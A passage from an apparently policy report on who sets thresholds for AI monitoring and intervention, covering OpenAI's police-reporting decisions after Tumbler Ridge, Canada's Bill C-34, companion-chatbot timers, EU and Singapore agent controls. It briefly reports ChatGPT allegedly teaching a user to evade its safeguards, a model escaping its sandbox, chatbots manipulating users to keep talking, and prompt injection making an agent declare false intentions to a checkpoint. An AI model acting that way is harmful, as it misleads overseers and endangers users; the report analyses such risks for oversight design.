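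Citing unnamed sources, the Wall Street Journal reported that Van Rootselaar had, over several days, described scenarios involving gun violence, and that about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the messages might point to real violence and urged the company's leaders to contact the Canadian authorities, but the leaders decided against it. 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian summary of that report, adds that local police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had visited the home several times over mental health and temporarily removed guns from it.

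British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco in September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended reporting the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account to the RCMP, that the company's leaders refused, and that one phone call could have prevented the killings. It also alleges that OpenAI advertised protections that were inadequate. Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that no court has tested these allegations. OpenAI responded by offering condolences and promising to keep working with governments and police. It had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. The province replies that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report the account.

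The most important missing evidence is the conversations, which OpenAI refused to give to the province. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that a Mother Jones journalist has since published some of them and says ChatGPT taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. Without the full record, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers' threshold was bad or they misapplied a reasonable one.

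It is also unclear whether a phone call would have prevented the attack. The police had already acted on concerns about the household, and the shooting still happened. But a report about days of violent scenarios might have persuaded them to do more.

### What OpenAI changed

The software worked as intended in June 2025, when it flagged the account and passed it to people. If there was a failure, it was in the decision about whether to involve the police, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped.

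OpenAI's old criteria for reporting a user required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and its reviewers looked for signs of planning. Under the new criteria, OpenAI may report a user who never mentions a target, a method or a time, if there may still be a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

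That is plausible but hard to check, because everyone now knows what the user did, and hindsight makes ambiguous messages look like warnings. A better test would give reviewers a mixed set of accounts from that month, without identifying the shooter's, and count how many they would report under the new criteria. If they reported three, the new threshold would look sensible, but if they reported 3,000, the police would have had trouble finding the right one.

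O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. But OpenAI had closed the account some time before that, and a new threshold doesn't affect old cases unless someone reviews them again. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention a review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. The ban also made things worse in one respect, because it ended the monitoring of an account that reviewers already considered dangerous, and the user moved to one they didn't know about.

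OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Solomon responded that the government had not yet seen a detailed plan for these measures, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that Altman later apologised publicly for not alerting the police.

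### More than 200 reports in three months

OpenAI made over 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little more than two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company hasn't published how many reports came from each country, how many concerned a specific victim, how many led to an arrest or how the total compares with earlier quarters. This number therefore doesn't show whether the new criteria have made reports more common.

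Two a day is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI also reports child sexual exploitation to a US clearing house. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, and an illegal image is usually easier to recognise than a dangerous intention.

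OpenAI says its reports to the police are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news stories. In one, a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The police held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who objects that OpenAI handed over only his messages and not ChatGPT's replies.

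Reporting the user may have saved a child's life, or it may have deprived an innocent man of his freedom for almost two months. The lawyer's complaint is fair either way, because someone reading only the user's half of a conversation can't tell whether the user raised an idea or was answering a question. A company that reports a customer could easily include both halves.

OpenAI will publish a report on community safety every six months, starting in early 2027. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing outcomes or error rates.

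### What Bill C-34 would require

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. Its division on chatbots would change who sets the threshold for telling the police. Most of the public argument has been about the bill's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, which doesn't apply to chatbots.

The chatbot rules would cover any publicly available system that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, provided it has enough users. The government would set that number later. The wording depends on what a system can do, not on what its maker intends, so general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude may well fall under it, according to the law firm Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*

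The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) requires one automatic intervention. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service. The service must suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user talk to a human.

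Operators would also have to reduce the risk that their chatbots pose as people or as licensed professionals, encourage violence or self-harm, or manipulate users into an emotional attachment that isolates them from others. Users would get a way to report such behaviour and a person at the company to contact.

Some advocates want chatbots to end a conversation in a crisis, not only interrupt it. Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* describes the case of Alice Carrier, who died by suicide in Montreal in July 2025. A lawsuit by her mother alleges that ChatGPT first suggested getting help but later echoed Carrier's distrust of helplines. OpenAI had not responded, and no court has tested the claim. If the claim is true, a single interruption would not have been enough. But cutting someone off can also do harm, particularly at night when nobody else is awake,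 and the bill allows the conversation to resume.

Bill C-34 is less definite about notifying the police. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when and how a company should notify the RCMP and what information it should pass on. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because the suspected risk need not be imminent, though the Commission could choose narrower circumstances.

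The bill doesn't directly require companies to call the police. Regulations could add further measures for these emergencies, but the guidelines are recommendations. Companies would have to submit a safety plan that includes any criteria they use for such reports, the number they made and the agencies that received them. They would publish most of the plan, but not the circumstances of individual reports. This would provide some of the information missing from OpenAI's figure of 200, but not the outcomes of the reports.

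Bill C-34 states that nothing in it requires companies to search proactively for harmful content. In practice, a chatbot can't interrupt a user who mentions suicide unless software assesses what every user writes. The bill exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not conversations with chatbots.

The House of Commons approved the bill in principle on 29 October 2026, and a committee began hearings in November. By 5 December one day of public testimony remained, with amendments to follow in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill must then pass a final vote in the House and go through the Senate. According to a government estimate cited by an opposition MP in the debate, setting up the Commission and writing its first rules could take another 12 to 18 months or more. *Has the Government Read Its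 Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) criticises the government for leaving so much to later regulations and to a regulator that does not yet exist. Canadian guidance on when to call the police is therefore unlikely before 2028, and until then each company will use its own threshold.

### Should companies tell the police sooner?

The best argument for a lower threshold is that companies and police know different things. OpenAI's reviewers had the conversations, while the police knew about the mental health visits and the guns. Neither set of facts may have looked like an imminent threat on its own, and nobody can combine them if a company waits until a conversation alone proves the danger.

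The cost formula from the beginning of the report supports a low threshold too, but it needs a correction, because a report to the police doesn't always prevent the violence. Let $e$ be the share of attacks that a report would prevent. Reporting is then worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + e\,C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless report. If reports always prevented attacks, a company should report whenever the chance of an attack exceeded 0.1%. If they prevented one attack in ten, the threshold would be about 1%. Both are far below what most people would call "credible and imminent". These thresholds are only as reliable as the assumed ratio, though, and a needless report can do much more harm than an awkward conversation on the doorstep. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or a court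 may keep an innocent person in custody for weeks.

False alarms are also certain to be common, because very few people who talk about violence commit it. At a threshold of 1%, almost everyone near that threshold would be harmless. OpenAI says it weighs the distress that a needless police visit causes users and their families. Too many reports would also take up police time and make the serious ones harder to find.

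Police could partly address this by checking a report against their own records before deciding whether to visit anyone. A mistaken records check does much less harm than a mistaken visit, so it justifies a lower threshold. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a check would have turned up the earlier visits and the guns. The direct contact that OpenAI promised Canadian police would make such checks easier. The person would still end up in a police file without knowing it, so there would have to be rules on how long police keep these reports and what else they may use them for.

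Privacy is the harder objection to answer, because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Those with violent or suicidal thoughts may stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect the police to hear about it. They would then lose a source of help, and the company would be less able to notice them. Supporters of reporting users sooner can point out that therapists in many places may or must break confidentiality over a serious threat, and people still go to them. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask more questions before deciding. OpenAI's reviewers read strangers' conversations, and nothing in OpenAI's account of its process suggests that they talk to the user first.

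Critics of Bill C-34 expect it to discourage lawful speech. Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech* reports that Josh Dehaas of the Canadian Constitution Foundation told MPs that companies facing heavy penalties would remove too much, because they couldn't know in advance which decisions the Commission would criticise. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports a similar worry from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association. The Epoch Times' opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* applies the argument to chatbots and predicts that they will become intermediaries between users and the police. A legal summary on Mondaq puts the maximum penalty at C$20 million or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

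Companies do have an incentive to over-report, but it probably comes less from the police guidelines than these critics suggest, since the bill attaches no duty to them. Lawsuits such as British Columbia's put more direct pressure on companies to report anyone who might turn out to be dangerous. No one has yet sued as prominently over a needless report, so companies face more legal risk from failing to report than from reporting too much. Published guidelines could even reduce over-reporting, because a company that followed them could cite them in court. The Commission would also have to consider privacy and freedom of expression when writing them.

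Companies are restricting speech even where no law requires it. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking and even if the information is available elsewhere. A historian or crime novelist will therefore get the same less detailed answer as a would-be attacker. ChatGPT will also withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even when they show no sign of violent intent. Because it estimates users' ages from their behaviour, it will sometimes mistake adults for teenagers. Those adults can correct the mistake by proving their age to an outside company.

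There is a stronger case for lowering the threshold for a records check than for sending officers to someone's home. But the case for either depends on how many reports led to something serious and how many attackers had used a chatbot without anyone reporting them. Only companies and police have those numbers.

### Timers for companion chatbots

Lawmakers have been more willing to set numerical thresholds in law when the risk is dependence on a chatbot. Companion chatbots simulate a friend, partner or confidant, and some people talk to them for hours a day. New York and California both set the threshold at three hours.

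| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Who gets the reminder | All users | Users the company knows are minors |
| When | At the start, and at least every three hours of continued use | At least every three hours of continued use |
| Content | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is not human, and the user should take a break |
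| Enforcement | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Lawsuits by people the violation has injured, for at least $1,000 per violation |

New York's law only requires the reminder to state that the chatbot isn't human, though it is often described as a break reminder. Both New York and California also require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how many of these referrals they made.

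In both states, software takes the final step, and the user can ignore it. A timer appeals to legislators because it requires no judgement about anyone's state of mind, no employee has to read the conversation, and an inspector can check it with a clock. But hours of use are a poor measure of danger. A user can talk about suicide in the first five minutes or spend four harmless hours on an interactive story. The word "continued" also leaves unclear how long a pause resets the timer, so a teenager who talks to a companion for 50 minutes at a time, six times a day, might never get a reminder.

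Another weakness of California's rule is that it protects only users the company knows are minors, so a company that doesn't try to find out has to send fewer reminders.

### Whether reminders help

There is little direct evidence on the three-hour reminders, so most of the argument relies on evidence from similar cases. Bjørseth and colleagues (2021) combined studies of pop-up messages that interrupt gamblers and found moderate effects on how they gambled, which is somewhat encouraging. But some of those studies took place in laboratories, and a message about money lost gives people a more concrete reason to stop than a message about time spent with a companion chatbot.

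The objection to reminding users that a chatbot isn't human is that they may already know. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026), in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, argue that people who grow attached to a chatbot usually know what it is. Some confide in it because a machine won't judge them or gossip. Reminding a lonely person that their closest companion isn't real might only deepen their distress. This argument draws on related research rather than a trial of the reminders, but it suggests that encouraging users to take a break is safer than telling them nobody is there.

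A chatbot can also undermine a reminder to take a break. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular companion apps respond when users say goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something, and in experiments these tactics kept people talking for much longer. A company could comply with the three-hour rule and still let its chatbot talk the user out of the break. Bill C-34's provision on manipulative attachment targets this behaviour directly, which seems more promising than a timed reminder but is much harder to enforce.

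It is not even clear that long use causes harm. In a four-week trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), with nearly a thousand people, those who used a chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use, in which case a reminder that shortens the session would not address the underlying loneliness.

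Drivers in the Tesla study learned when to expect a warning and responded to it without becoming more attentive. People could easily respond the same way to a message that appears every three hours in the same words. Companies could test this fairly cheaply by randomly varying the wording and timing, then measuring both whether people log off and how they feel a week later.

### When a person has to take over

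China's internet regulator proposed a more demanding system in December 2025, in draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction. The system combines a timer with a judgement about the user, though the final rules may differ.

After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up or similar message would remind the user to pause. Providers would also have to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. Providers could not make dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. If a user explicitly talked about suicide or self-harm, a human employee would have to take over the conversation, and the provider would have to notify a guardian or emergency contact. Minors and older people would supply those contacts when they registered.

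A dependence score measures the danger more directly than usage time does, but it requires much more surveillance, because software has to build a psychological profile of every user to find the few who need help. The draft sets no threshold at which attachment becomes addiction, so each provider would have to choose its own. Unlike with OpenAI's trusted contact, older people would have to name an emergency contact to register. An automatic call to a guardian could endanger a young person whose family is causing the crisis.

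Human takeover is the most ambitious form of intervention, and it would require a large staff. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Spending 20 minutes with each of them would take 400,000 hours a week, or 10,000 employees working 40 hours a week without a break. The employees would need training, and they would have to cover every language and time zone.

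A provider that can't hire so many people has an incentive to raise the threshold until its staff can handle the number of takeovers. The same problem arises when a security team sets its alarms by how many it can handle. Bill C-34 avoids this by having chatbots send users to existing crisis services instead of the company's own employees, but that moves the shortage to the helplines. The bill requires the chatbot company to ensure that the service is available when the chatbot sends someone there, even though the company doesn't control how many people are answering the phones.

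## Who sets the thresholds

Different bodies chose the thresholds in the six cases, and in most of them somebody else could influence the choice.

| Case | Who chose the threshold | Who else had a say |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The developers of Auto-GCAS and Boeing | Test pilots, whose comfort set a limit for Auto-GCAS; the FAA, which certified the 737 MAX |
| Trading halts | The stock exchanges | The SEC, which approves changes after public comment |
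| Driver monitoring | Governments in a UN working party, and the European Commission | Carmakers, which lobby and may warn drivers sooner |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Administrators and users, who can add rules |
| Agents inside AI companies | The company that runs them | Nobody outside the company |
| Chatbots | OpenAI for reports to the police; New York and California for reminders | A province and victims' families, through lawsuits |

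The parties that could set the thresholds differ in what they know, what they stand to lose from a bad threshold, how fast they can revise one, and who can hold them to account.

| Setter | What it knows | Costs it bears | Time to revise | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the monitor works and where it failed in tests | Lost sales after false alarms; recalls and lawsuits after misses | Days to months | Customers, shareholders, sometimes a safety regulator |
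| Deploying organisation | Its own work, staff and accidents | Delays and damage to its own business | Hours to weeks | Its owners, clients and regulator |
| Individual user | What they meant to do | Their own time and safety, but not harm to others | Seconds | Often nobody |
| Industry body | Pooled experience of competing firms | Its members' costs | Months to years | Its members, and a regulator if one must approve |
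| Regulator | Accident reports from many firms, but little daily detail | Blame, mostly for disasters | Months to years | Government, legislature and courts |
| Legislature | What experts, lobbyists and the public tell it | Lost votes | Years | Voters |
| Court | One case in great detail, after the harm | Almost none | Years, and only if someone sues | Higher courts |

Boeing had a simulator result in 2012 that showed how badly an unintended MCAS activation could go, but that knowledge alone didn't produce good thresholds. The people who would die in such an activation had no part in the design. The Auto-GCAS test pilots were better placed to judge, because pilots like them would suffer from both needless pull-ups and missed ones.

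Few users are in that position. A developer who loosens Claude Code's rules saves their own time but may destroy a colleague's work. Similarly, a drunk driver who could set the car's alcohol limit would be risking other people's lives.

Legislatures tend to set numbers that an inspector can check, such as three hours of chatbot use, and leave numbers that are harder to check to somebody else. Congress ordered a rule requiring equipment that stops impaired drivers, but didn't say how many sober drivers the equipment may stop. Courts seldom set a number. If British Columbia wins its case against OpenAI, AI companies will learn that OpenAI should have reported one particular user, but not how dangerous a user must seem before they have to report one. A judgment against a company does make missed cases more expensive for it, which gives it a reason to lower its threshold.

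### What the EU AI Act leaves to companies

The EU AI Act divides the work between developers and deployers and sets almost no thresholds itself. Three of its articles cover the monitoring of "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants. For example, an employer might buy a program that scores applicants and rejects those below a cut-off.

*Article 14* requires the developer to design the program so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse a result, and stop it safely. The developer builds some oversight measures into the program and identifies others for the employer to carry out. The companies decide how many rejections somebody should check, how long a check should take and what should make that person stop the program. The article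 sets a number only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

*Article 26* requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the program according to the developer's instructions, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the program may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use.

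This duty resembles an automatic intervention, but a person has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. If the program began rejecting women slightly more often than equally qualified men, one employer might suspend it that day and another might wait for a larger sample.

*Article 72* requires the developer to monitor the program throughout its life after the sale, by collecting and analysing performance data under a written plan and checking that the program still complies with the Act. The developer largely decides which data to collect, how often to examine them and how far accuracy can fall before a correction is needed. The original Act required the European Commission to issue a binding template for the plan. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the template with guidance, which would leave developers even more to decide.

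The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. Article 72 depends on the same classification, so in practice it takes effect on the same dates.

The Act would have changed little in the six cases anyway. It excludes military systems and leaves aircraft and cars mostly to their own safety laws. Trading halts, coding agents and general chatbots aren't on its high-risk list, unless somebody uses an agent or chatbot for a listed purpose such as recruitment.

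Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that laws like this one define only broad boundaries, and that voluntary technical standards are often more precise. One of their examples is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification that covers whether people can observe an AI system and take control of it. They also describe a "human in command" role, in which people set goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds in advance and the AI operates within them. The Act mostly gives that role to the companies that build and use the system.

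### One payment under Singapore's framework

*Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper dated 3 July 2026, is closer to a working design. It describes a checkpoint between an AI agent's decision and its execution. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, developed SAFR with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*.

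In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer lets its agent pay invoices of up to S$100,000, but its bank wants a person to review any first payment of more than S$20,000 to a supplier. The agent is about to pay a new supplier's S$50,000 invoice. Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026) reprints an announcement from MAS in which financial institutions set the risk boundaries.

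1. *Declaration.* The agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Here it would contain the amount, the supplier's account and the purchase order that matches the invoice.
2. *Authorisation.* The checkpoint looks the agent up in a register before it does anything else. It then needs the agent's mandate, which covers this payment because S$50,000 is below the manufacturer's limit.
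3. *Checks.* The checkpoint compares the payment with the bank's rulebook. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains that these rules can come from company policy, regulation, the terms of a product or the customer's own mandate.
4. *Decision.* A "disposition engine" chooses one of four outcomes: deny the payment, escalate it to a person, execute it, or execute it and flag it for monitoring. This payment is large, hard to reverse and the first to this supplier, so the engine escalates it.
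5. *Human review.* A bank employee examines the envelope and approves or rejects the payment.
6. *Record.* The bank adds the case to a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) describes the last three steps in more detail. The disposition engine weighs five factors: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. According to the white paper, escalation in today's systems is often just an email or a dashboard flag, with no deadline or audit record. The log must include the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time each stage took. If the supplier turned out to be a fraud, an investigator could use the log to find out whether the mandate was too generous, the bank's rule was too lax,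 or the employee approved the payment after only four seconds.

The envelope is the weakest part of the design, because the agent writes it. The white paper acknowledges that an attacker who has planted instructions in the agent's material could get it to submit a false but consistent account. Claude Code reduces this risk by withholding the agent's messages from the classifier. SAFR could reduce it through one of the two installation methods that Fintech News Singapore describes. In the first, the agent produces the record itself. In the second, a gateway intercepts the agent's requests to other systems, so the bank can compare the actual request with what the agent declared. Boksic, who recommends an independent record of this kind, writes for Treblle, a company that sells one, but the argument doesn't depend on who supplies it.

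MAS plans to test a similar division of responsibility in corporate treasury management, where companies would set their agents' mandates and banks would set the controls. In November, its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, asked who is responsible if an agent exceeds its instructions, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*.

The bank can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing who would bear the loss from a bad payment. Suppose reviewing a S$50,000 payment costs the bank S$20 and always catches an error. If the bank would have to refund the full amount, then under the cost formula it should review the payment when the chance of an error is above 0.04%. If it would bear a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 0.4%. If the customer would bear all of it, a review would protect only the bank's reputation.

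In The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*, Bryan Keasberry of the compliance software company Fenergo says that a bank's risk, compliance, operations and business teams all have to agree on how much human review each decision needs. Keasberry considers reaching that agreement harder than building the technology.

SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, as Baker McKenzie (2026) emphasises. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier frameworks MAS developed with industry now shape its supervision. MAS is also finalising broader guidelines on AI risk. Its consultation draft (Monetary Authority of Singapore, 2025) calls for board oversight, monitoring and change controls in proportion to the risk.

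Singapore's guidance for other industries follows the same approach. The government technology agency, IMDA, lists factors that determine an agent's risk, such as what it can do, whether its actions are reversible and how autonomous it is. The digital ministry, MDDI, expects the organisations that deploy AI to choose controls that match the risk, so they set the thresholds themselves.

### Where a threshold of 0.70 comes from

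Companies that set numerical thresholds rarely publish their reasons. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), written by researchers at an AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, is an exception. Its protocol determines whether a company should automate a job at all, so its thresholds apply before any agent starts work. The thresholds are a research proposal, not Santander's policy.

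To qualify for automation, a job must first promise a net benefit of at least 15%. The protocol then scores it from 0 to 1 on four risks, in this order:

| Risk | If the score is 0.70 or more |
|---|---|
| Loss of know-how that nobody can fully write down | A person keeps the job |
| Loss of a fallback when automated systems fail | A person keeps the job |
| Conflict with present or future regulation | AI does the work under human supervision |
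| Loss of trust among customers and staff | AI assists, but a person decides |

A job that passes all four must also have a weighted average below 0.60. Otherwise AI does the work under supervision. This last check catches jobs that score, say, 0.65 on everything.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues give three grounds for 0.70. One is that some losses are hard to reverse. A company that keeps a person in a job can still automate it later, but it can't easily recover expertise that has left. This is a good reason for caution, but it would support 0.50 just as well. For 0.70 in particular, they say that damage above this level has historically been irreparable, citing two books on tacit knowledge from 1995 and 2010. The laboratory devised its scale after both books were published, so neither book can contain measurements of damage on that scale.

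Another ground is regulation. They say a regulatory score above 0.70 marks jobs whose automation would break present or imminent rules in at least one of the five jurisdictions where they are piloting the protocol. The score gives a weight of 0.4 each to the consequences of a decision and the jurisdiction, and 0.2 to the cost of bringing human oversight back. Their paper cites employment decisions as an area where the EU AI Act requires human oversight, so hiring is a fair test of the score.

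A hiring job handles sensitive data but doesn't directly affect customers or involve credit, so it scores only 0.11 for consequences. Even with the highest possible values for everything else, its regulatory score is

$$0.4\times 0.11 + 0.4\times 1 + 0.2\times 1 \approx 0.64.$$

The job therefore passes the regulatory check even in a country whose law requires human oversight of it. The final average would exceed the threshold only if the job's other three scores were fairly high, averaging about 0.58. A score above 0.70 may well indicate a legal conflict, but a lower score doesn't rule one out.

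The third ground is a sensitivity test on four invented job profiles. Three of them fail a check, with deciding scores of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.83, so the 0.70 threshold could rise by at least 14% without changing the results. It could also fall to 0.33, so the examples are no evidence for 0.70 over 0.40. They support the 0.60 limit even less, though the researchers say they calibrated it on them, because only one job, invoice entry, reaches the final check, and its average is 0.10.

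The inputs involve judgement too. If two analysts disagree about whether customers expect to deal with a human, their trust scores differ by 0.10, which is enough to change the outcome for a job near the threshold. Nobody has measured how often analysts disagree. The protocol also counts the morale and number of people doing the job as a risk to the company, but leaves out how losing the job would harm them.

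The numbers therefore rest almost entirely on judgement. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say openly that the laboratory's staff agreed on the weights and thresholds among themselves in early 2026, and that a comparison with past automation decisions has no results yet. Most companies probably have no better evidence for their thresholds, and few publish enough for an outsider to find a gap like the one for hiring.

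### Separating the setter from the operator

The main argument against letting operators set thresholds is that they put their own interests first, as the bank did in the card-payment example at the beginning of the report. A company under pressure from a late product or a shortage of reviewers can raise a threshold to solve its own problem, and outsiders may not notice. OpenAI may have been right to restore access to the model that had escaped its sandbox, but it was judging the safety of a model it had built and wanted to use.

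Even without a government, an organization can separate the people who set an AI system's thresholds from those who run it. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company recommends that functionally independent staff review a bank's high-risk AI systems. These staff would name the person accountable for the decision and specify which events require a new assessment. If the bank lacked the competence or independence for this, it would bring in qualified outsiders. The company has a commercial interest in such assessments, but banks already separate the people who take risks from those who set the limits. Independent staff still work for the bank, however, so they protect customers from its decisions less well than they protect it from a careless department.

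Operators reply that outsiders lack the data. This is largely true for chatbots and internal agents, since only the company has the conversations and logs. But the SEC's staff analysed the single-share trading pauses of August 2015 in detail because they could get the trading data. Lack of data is therefore a reason to give a regulator or auditor access, at least where privacy allows it.

Operators also object that fixed numbers become outdated, as the exchanges' original 250-point limit did. Nikhil Rathi, who runs the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, said in June 2026 that legislation "will never keep up" with AI, PYMNTS reports. He wants regulators to rely more on judgement, though with detailed rules in some areas. But the 250-point limit became so outdated because it was set in points, and the exchanges eventually switched to percentages, which stay meaningful when share prices rise.

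Singapore offers some support for the objection that strict rules move activity elsewhere. Many banks there have no approved way for a customer's AI agent to use an account, so some customers give the agent their password, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) advises against this and is developing a "Know Your Agent" protocol, which would let a bank check whom an agent represents and what it may do. A ban can therefore push people towards something less safe, but that doesn't mean the banks' own thresholds would be the right ones once an approved route exists.

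A milder version of this objection concerns duplicated work. ASIFMA (2026), a trade body for financial firms in Asia, asked MAS to rely on its existing technology rules and avoid parallel processes. That is reasonable if the existing rules already cover the risk, and a firm can have someone independent set its thresholds without duplicating paperwork.

These replies are strongest against an outsider who sets every detail. The cost formula suggests a better division, in which the operator estimates the probability of harm, which it usually knows best, and the comparison of the costs of a miss and a false alarm includes everyone affected.

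A regulator could set the error rates it will accept and leave the operator to find the score at which its monitor achieves them. To stay within the same 10% limit on misses, a company might have to block actions that score above 0.62 with one model and above 0.48 with its successor. The regulator would need test cases that the operator had never had access to, since the operator could otherwise tune its monitor to the test.

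### How to change a threshold

Adjustable thresholds are easy to abuse. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues warn that an institution could adjust their protocol until it approved the cuts managers already wanted. They propose logging each change with a version number, a date and the approver's signature. The log prevents secret changes, but a manager can still sign for a bad one, such as an increase from 0.70 to 0.90.

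A log is therefore more useful if each entry also includes a reason that later evidence could contradict. "Will halve false alarms and add no more than two misses a month" is easy to check after three months if the organisation publishes its error rates, while a vague reason such as "improves the user experience" is hard to refute. Anthropic published both kinds of error for Claude Code's classifier, so outsiders could work out the downside of its second stage. OpenAI has published too little about its reports to the police for anyone to make a similar assessment.

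*Trial periods* work well for events that happen often. The price bands for single shares began as a pilot and triggered often enough for the exchanges to find and correct faults. The market-wide halts were also a pilot, but nearly eight years passed between the choice of the present thresholds and the first halt. For such rare events, an organisation can replay past data, or run the new threshold alongside the old one without acting on it and record where they differ. SAFR's fourth outcome, in which a payment goes ahead with a flag, would let a bank test a stricter rule without blocking payments. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has also released an open-source version of SAFR for experiments. Neither replaying data nor running a threshold without acting on it would have revealed the magnet effect in China, because traders react only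 to a halt that can happen.

*Review dates* keep thresholds from staying in place out of habit. The Santander protocol would set them by projecting each score forward, though its software can't do this yet. In the protocol's example, a job has a regulatory score of 0.62 that rises by 0.05 a year. The score would reach 0.70 after about 19 months, but the protocol projects scores only one, three and five years ahead, so it would schedule the review for year three. The quarterly checks it prescribes for automated jobs might catch the problem sooner. Reviews after particular events are also useful. US exchanges, for example, must hold one whenever the market falls by more than 5%.

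Some threshold changes can't wait for the usual approval. China's regulator suspended its circuit breaker on the evening of its second failure, and a company whose monitor is under attack may have only minutes to act. A sensible rule would allow an emergency change at once but cancel it after, say, 30 days unless the usual body approves it. The rule should cover tightening as well as loosening, because a stricter threshold isn't always safer and could, for example, send police to the homes of more people who have done nothing wrong.

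Appeals help the person affected and also provide evidence about the threshold. If reviewers reverse a third of all bans, the threshold for banning users is probably too low. But appeals reveal only false alarms, because people don't appeal when a monitor fails to flag them. Misses come to light through accidents, investigations and lawsuits. An organisation would keep raising its threshold if it responded only to appeals, and keep lowering it if it responded only to misses.

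## How much control people lose

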